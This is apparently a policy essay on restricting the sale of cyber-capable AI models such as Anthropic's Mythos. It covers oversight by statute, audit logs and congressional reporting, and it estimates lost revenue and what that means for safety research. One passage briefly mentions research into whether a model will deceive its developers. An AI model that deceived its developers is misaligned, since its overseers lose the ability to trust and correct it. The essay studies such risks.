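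Poorer countries may never get onto the list. Anthropic thought that, for most of Glasswing's June members, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. An attack on the national power company of a country with five million people would affect far fewer. Such a country still gets the fixes to shared software, but probably nobody on the list will check its tax system for flaws.

Open-weight models give these countries an alternative. A government that has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, provided it has the computers and the engineers. But it would be relying on an older model with weak safeguards, and by the time that model is good enough to find a flaw, attackers may be using it too. As open-weight models improve, threatening to cut a country off becomes somewhat less effective. The United States has the most leverage over other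 countries during the same few months in which restricted sale does the most good.

### What could limit these powers

Congress could define by statute which models the government may restrict, who decides, what evidence they need, and how long a restriction can last. It could also require written reasons and the same treatment for every lab. Anthropic asked for something like this in June. A company that sells a restricted product gains from predictable rules, as do its customers and competitors.

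In the Pentagon case, two judges and a dissenter disagreed about whether the same definition covered an honest company with an awkward contract. To avoid a similar dispute, a law on cyber models should state plainly whether the government may act against a lab because of its terms of use.

An appeal over who is on a customer list may need to be fast to be useful. Anthropic waited 177 days after the designation for its final ruling in California and 206 days for its ruling in Washington. Both waits were longer than the head start in exploit writing, which is a little under five months, so a company that won an ordinary lawsuit might find that the list no longer mattered. Temporary orders are quicker, and the California court had suspended the government's measures by late March, within about four weeks.

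A useful appeal would therefore need a first decision within days, from judges who can see classified evidence and call on their own technical experts. Without such experts, judges tend to trust the government on national security, as the Washington court did. Rejected customers would need a similar appeal, since a small utility can't afford to sue Anthropic or the Commerce Department.

Competition limits what any one lab can demand, because a bank that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI or Google. It does much less to limit the government, which restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks in June. Competition also weakens a lab's ethical limits, because an agency that dislikes them can buy from a less strict lab. Foreign suppliers would give customers more independence, but the lab's home government might regard that as a threat.

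A lab can keep audit logs of who uses an unfiltered model, including its own executives, and what they use it for. The logs would help catch abuse that a small group could otherwise hide. They are also a security risk, because they may describe flaws that nobody has fixed.

The lab could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, as Anthropic does for unpublished flaws, so that an investigator could later check that the lab hadn't altered the log. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the lab had left anything out, so someone independent would also have to check the recording system. A government that runs a model on its own isolated network would need the same checks.

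Congress could require the administration to give a committee every directive like the June one within days, even if the text stays secret. It could also require public counts of customers approved and refused, with the reasons. Those counts might also reveal little, since the government's reporting on software flaws it had disclosed gave a single number for one year and showed little about the flaws it had kept secret. Legislators from the president's party may not press for more.

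Courts could provide a different check by requiring police to get a warrant before they use a model to break into someone's phone. But a warrant protects only one target at a time, and it doesn't help someone abroad whom a spy agency wants to watch.

Internal use needs its own rule. If a model passes a set level of hacking skill, the lab could be required to report it within a few days of staff first using it, whether or not the lab plans to sell it. The report would go to several bodies, including at least one outside the executive branch, so that the president's officials wouldn't be the only ones with early knowledge of what might be the world's best hacking tool.

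## What restricted sale does to the labs' revenue and safety work

A lab that keeps its best cyber model from most customers loses sales, and some people think it also loses the means to make AI safer. They argue that revenue from wide sales pays for computing power and safety research, and that a lab with the best models can then set standards that competitors feel they have to match. If they are right, a careful lab that restricts too much will end up with less money and influence than careless ones.

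The argument is strongest on revenue. It is weakest on safety research, which Anthropic could afford even if it were much poorer.

### What the labs earn, and from whom

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned share sale, and added third-quarter results in an amended version a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It had made $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and $11.6 billion between April and June 2026. Anthropic still made an operating loss, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under expensive short-term deals. Excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, it had a profit margin of 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped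 in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and is still far from profitable (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). By the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

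The two companies' third-quarter revenues total about $108 billion when annualised. That fits the $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July that the writer Benjamin Todd counted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

Governments probably account for very little of the labs' revenue. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning $200 million in just over a day. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, yet its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter.

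Even heavy government use brings in only modest revenue. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through OpenAI. That many tokens would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million at the list prices of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, depending on the mix of input and output. The higher figure comes to $144 million a year, which is less than 0.3% of OpenAI's revenue.

A lab might hope to make up for lost customers by charging more for a scarce product. Anthropic's prices have moved the other way:

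| Model | Month | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 | $125 |
| Mythos 5 | June | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 |

Approved customers pay no more for Mythos than the public pays for the filtered Fable models, even though organisations lobbied for access to Mythos. Anthropic may be undercharging on purpose, or it may expect customers to go to OpenAI if it charges more.

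### How much a lab would lose

The cost of restriction depends mostly on what else the lab sells and what its rivals do. A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

Annual loss = R × s × (1 − a) × d

R is the lab's annual revenue, and s is the share of it that customers would spend on the withheld models. The lab keeps the share a of that spending that comes from approved customers. Of the remaining spending, it loses a share d because customers go elsewhere or buy less, and the rest goes to its weaker models.

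R here is $67.8 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. All the other values are assumptions. For restricted sale, a is 30%, because large companies are the most likely to get approval and Anthropic's top five customers bring in about 25% of its revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If only governments could buy, a would be far lower, so the last row uses 1%. "Strong" means at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

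| What the lab withholds | What rivals do | s | a | d | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unfiltered version of its newest model | Sell filtered models | 5% | 30% | 50% | $1.2 billion |
| Its newest model in every form | Hold back too | 40% | 30% | 10% | $1.9 billion |
| Its newest model in every form | Sell theirs | 40% | 30% | 50% | $9.5 billion |
| All strong models | Hold back too | 90% | 30% | 30% | $12.8 billion |
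| All strong models | Sell theirs | 90% | 30% | 80% | $34.2 billion |
| All strong models, except to governments | Sell theirs | 90% | 1% | 80% | $48.3 billion |

The first row is closest to what Anthropic has done since June, and it costs under 2% of revenue. Withholding the newest model completely costs more, but the lab can stop withholding it once attackers catch up. Mythos Preview had a head start of roughly five months in exploit writing. Over that period, the loss in the third row would be about $4 billion, which is less than Anthropic spent on short-term computing in a single quarter.

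Withholding every strong model while rivals sell theirs would cost Anthropic half its revenue. Lower serving costs would offset little of that loss. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of the year at $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the restriction would turn an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion a quarter into a loss of nearly $5 billion. To make up the lost revenue, each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members would have to pay another $171 million a year. Only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spend more than $10 million.

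The least certain number is d, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra, which suggests that customers switch when a rival has something better. But Astra went on sale only in September, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, which shows that selling a leading model to everyone doesn't guarantee growth.

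The formula treats revenue as fixed, but revenue has been growing very fast. If a restriction cut Anthropic's growth from 47% a quarter to 30%, its quarterly revenue after six months would be $28.7 billion instead of $36.6 billion. Anthropic expects its growth to slow even without a restriction, which would make the difference smaller.

### The promises that make restriction harder

Revenue pays for computing power. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so customers were covering its running costs. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

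Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Tully examined $630 billion of the contracts in the October filing and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Most of its customers, by contrast, pay by usage and can leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

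A lab that signs such contracts is betting on wide sales years in advance. If its next model is too dangerous to sell widely, the lab will owe the same amount with less revenue to pay it. That gives it a strong reason to decide that its filters are good enough. A lab that wanted to keep the option of restricting its models would sign smaller or cancellable contracts and accept slower growth.

Wide sale also brings in money from people the lab should turn away. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At that rate, these customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months. Only some of that money can have involved hacking, but the total exceeds the estimated cost of withholding the unfiltered model.

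### Whether the money reaches safety research

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, but that figure probably includes the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers. If the two were separate, computing would have cost $12.1 billion in total. Tully puts computing costs in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's entire operating costs for that quarter. Research computing therefore probably cost closer to $7.3 billion.

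Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean 5% or 40%. If safety research gets 10% of research computing, that is roughly $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could pay for that much safety research for decades without selling anything, if it put safety ahead of its other commitments.

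Supporters of wide sale can reply that companies rarely choose that way. When revenue falls, managers tend to protect the work that will bring in more, and they may think safety research can wait. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns the lab's priorities, which growing revenue doesn't automatically fix.

OpenAI's experience suggests as much. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, while its business was growing rapidly. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

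Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but its misuse filters weren't ready for its next models in November. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, about 2% of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The money had been available for months, but the work got these extra staff only when management decided to reassign them.

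Amodei also argues that current models are a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Safety researchers do need the newest models, but they can study them at their own lab whether or not private companies, such as banks, can buy them.

Wide sale gives labs a commercial reason to make their safety filters more accurate. When the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked harmless requests, paying customers complained. A lab with 200 vetted customers has much less reason to build a filter that can distinguish an attacker from a programmer. If restricted sale lasted for years, labs might be badly prepared to sell more widely later. But commercial pressure does little to encourage research into whether a model will deceive its developers, since customers may never notice the results.

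### The race to the top

Anthropic's main reason for wanting to be a leading lab is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and shows that a company can follow it and still succeed, and competitors copy it to keep up. In his best example, which comes from hiring, Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

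Amodei admits that although the strategy works better for a company in the lead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also compete on safety, and that competitors then follow it in both. He believes Anthropic's own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", so getting everyone to match them isn't worth the extra speed. He also points out that, on Amodei's own account, a lab can influence the others from second place.

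If a careful lab's influence comes mainly from being first, restricted sale could weaken it by sending several billion dollars to a competitor. But if a strong second place is nearly as good, the lab can give up some sales without losing much influence.

Cyber models provide only modest evidence that a race to the top works. OpenAI started its vetting programme in February, two months before Anthropic's Glasswing, so it wasn't copying Anthropic. Anthropic's example may have encouraged Z.ai to give security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but only for two weeks. In any case, a lab sets this kind of example by restricting a model, so restricted sale is one way to pursue the strategy.

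Anthropic says it gave up revenue, and it did hold Mythos Preview back from the public for two months and refuse the Pentagon's terms. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, when both decisions were in effect. Anthropic may also have had a practical reason not to offer an expensive model to everyone, because it is so short of computing power that it pays extra for short-term deals. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term loss, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into its choice. He also thinks Anthropic downplays in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety.

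### Whether less money would slow the race

Some critics of the labs would welcome lower revenue, because it would leave less money for building more dangerous models. Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If customers' money is driving that acceleration, restricting sales looks like a way to slow it.

Restricted sale would do little to slow the field if only one lab adopted it. In the third row of the revenue table, much of the $9.5 billion that Anthropic loses would go to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer, which could spend it on the same kind of research. The field would slow down only if the leading labs all restricted their models, but their customers would then have nowhere better to go, so each lab would lose less. In the second row, the loss is only $1.9 billion, too little to slow a company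 with $146.6 billion available.

Restricting every strong model at every lab would have a larger effect, because the labs could no longer count on the revenue they need to pay for their computing contracts, and some would have to build fewer data centres. Businesses would also lose good programming tools because of a restriction meant for cyber capabilities. A government that wanted to slow AI development could do so more directly by limiting training.

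### Depending on the state

If governments were the only buyers of strong models, Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse them. When the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic could say no because the contract was worth about a day of its current revenue. A lab that got half its income from the Pentagon would risk its survival by insisting on a ban on mass surveillance.

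Private customers don't make a lab fully independent of government. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports from the prospectus that the dispute could lead some private customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A government can also stop private sales, as it did in June. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the June order might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

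Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Selling only to a few large companies would make that dependence worse. A lab can most easily refuse any one customer if it restricts only the unfiltered model and keeps earning most of its money from filtered versions that anyone can buy.
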